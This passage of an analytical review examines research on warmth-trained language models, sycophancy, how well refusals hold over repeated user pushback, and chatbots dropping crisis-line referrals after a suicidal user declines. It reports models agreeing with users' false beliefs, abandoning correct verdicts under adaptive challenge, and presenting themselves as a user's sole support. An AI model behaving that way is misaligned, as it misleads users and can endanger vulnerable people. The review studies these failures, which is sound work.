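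The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average across four sets of factual and medical questions. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This readiness to agree with users is called sycophancy.

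The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, even though they were willing to agree that London is in France. Their training data deliberately included refusals, so they had seen examples of saying no warmly. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can add warmth without weakening refusals. But the requests came from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful prompts, so the refusal rate doesn't show how the warm models would respond in the disputed cases, such as a borderline request for a forged doctor's note or a user who comes back upset.

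In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed the explanation. They suspected that much of the damage came from training on a narrow set of conversations, whatever the tone. To check, they trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, once with the original replies and once with warm versions. On many of the tests, the original replies did at least as much damage as the warm ones.

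Their safety results are the most relevant to refusals. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to 700 prompts from a safety test set. For the last column, the researchers matched the tone of the training replies to the topic.

| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 84 | 79 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93 | 87 | 89 | 87 |
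| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 89 | 86 | 92 |

Compared with the original replies, warm ones changed the safety score by 2 to 5 points, lowering it for two models and raising it for the third. These results don't consistently show that warmth made the models give in. The scores are also only a rough measure of whether a model gave in, because a safe reply isn't always a refusal.

The two teams' controls support different conclusions. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models on a cold version of the same conversations, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. That is hard to explain if the conversations themselves caused the damage. However, the cold replies were direct and concise, which might have offset some of the damage, whereas Shi and colleagues left the wording unchanged. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, so the training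 itself could have done more harm.

Shi and colleagues still found some evidence against warmth. In a second experiment, they trained on examples closer to the test questions, which reduced the general damage. They then compared models trained to be warm about everything with models trained to be warm only where it suited the topic. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models scored lower in all three cases (27% against 42%, 22% against 51%, and 55% against 62%). The test had only 125 questions, but it comes closer than the factual tests to measuring whether a model holds its position.

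A model's pleasant manner and its tendency to give way appear to be separable. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with a user's mistake and praising the user correspond to different patterns of internal activity, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken either behaviour without affecting the other. Neither behaviour is a refusal, though, and praise is only one part of warmth.

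In practice, cruder controls tend to change sycophancy and warmth together. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic but seven of them colder. On a smaller set of conversations, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of the four assistants tested colder. A company that tells its assistant to stand firm could therefore make its refusals curt without intending to.

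### Holding a position over several turns

Most of these tests stop after one reply, so they don't show what happens when a user asks again. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine models over ten turns of the kind of pushback a person might give, though the models were grading text rather than refusing requests. When the challenger repeated one mild objection, the models kept about 80% of their verdicts and made almost no further changes after the second turn. When the challenges adapted to their replies, they kept only about half. Where the correct verdict was known, the changes were mostly for the worse.

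If refusals behave like those verdicts, a user who pastes the same plea ten times gains little after the first couple of attempts. That would be fairly good for developers, except that the early successes are enough to reward users intermittently for asking again.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of persistence with the roles reversed, so that the user did the refusing. The test used 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and every chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. The user then declined with the first of ten fixed refusals, beginning with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The script moved to the next refusal only if the chatbot's reply still recommended help. A chatbot's score, from 0 to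 10, was the number of refusals after which it still recommended help.

Claude Opus 5.5 held out for the fewest refusals before dropping the recommendation, an average of 0.01, and Gemini 3.7 Flash for the most, 9.94. Eight of the chatbots dropped it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27% of all conversations still contained a recommendation after the tenth. Which chatbot the user was talking to mattered far more than what the user had disclosed. Chatbots held out for only 1.26 more refusals when the user had disclosed an intention to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead.

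Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Across the 17 chatbots, the correlation between that behaviour and persistence was −0.80, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

The two measures may partly capture one act of agreement. Some of the scripted refusals cast the chatbot as the user's support, including one that called it the only one the user could talk to. A chatbot that went along with the user would accept that role and drop the recommendation in the same reply. Presenting oneself as someone's support is also a much bigger step than saying "I'm sorry". And with 17 chatbots from eight companies, some of the pattern may reflect differences between companies unrelated to warmth.

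More importantly, people are allowed to decline a referral, so a chatbot that stops repeating one hasn't granted a request that its rules prohibit. A model could drop a referral and still refuse to forge a doctor's note, however many times the user asks. It may also keep checking on the user's safety. After users declined help, the four Claude models rarely recommended it again but asked about safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent in recommending help, asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies once the user had changed the subject.

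The study does show that a model can sound less apologetic without holding its position more firmly. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions, the newer version held its position less persistently, and in OpenAI's two lines average persistence fell by about half. By then, OpenAI's models had almost stopped apologising when they refused harmful requests, at least in Li and colleagues' sample.

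In 2024, *Rethinking harmless refusals* compared polite refusals with explicit rebuttals, which object openly to the request, and found that rebuttals were much better at preventing undesired replies later in the conversation. One plausible reason is that a model builds on its own earlier messages, and a clear objection gives it more to stay consistent with than a courteous excuse does. If so, the wording of a refusal could change both the user's estimate of whether a retry will work and the actual chance that it does.

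That result concerned models from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. The rebuttals and polite refusals also differed in more than warmth, since a rebuttal states a position that a polite refusal may leave out. "I'm sorry, but I won't write this, because it would be a forgery" might make a model just as consistent. If the benefit does depend on condemning the request, developers face a trade-off, because criticism also makes users feel accused. A rebuttal could then lower p by making the model more consistent, but raise r, the user's satisfaction in resisting.
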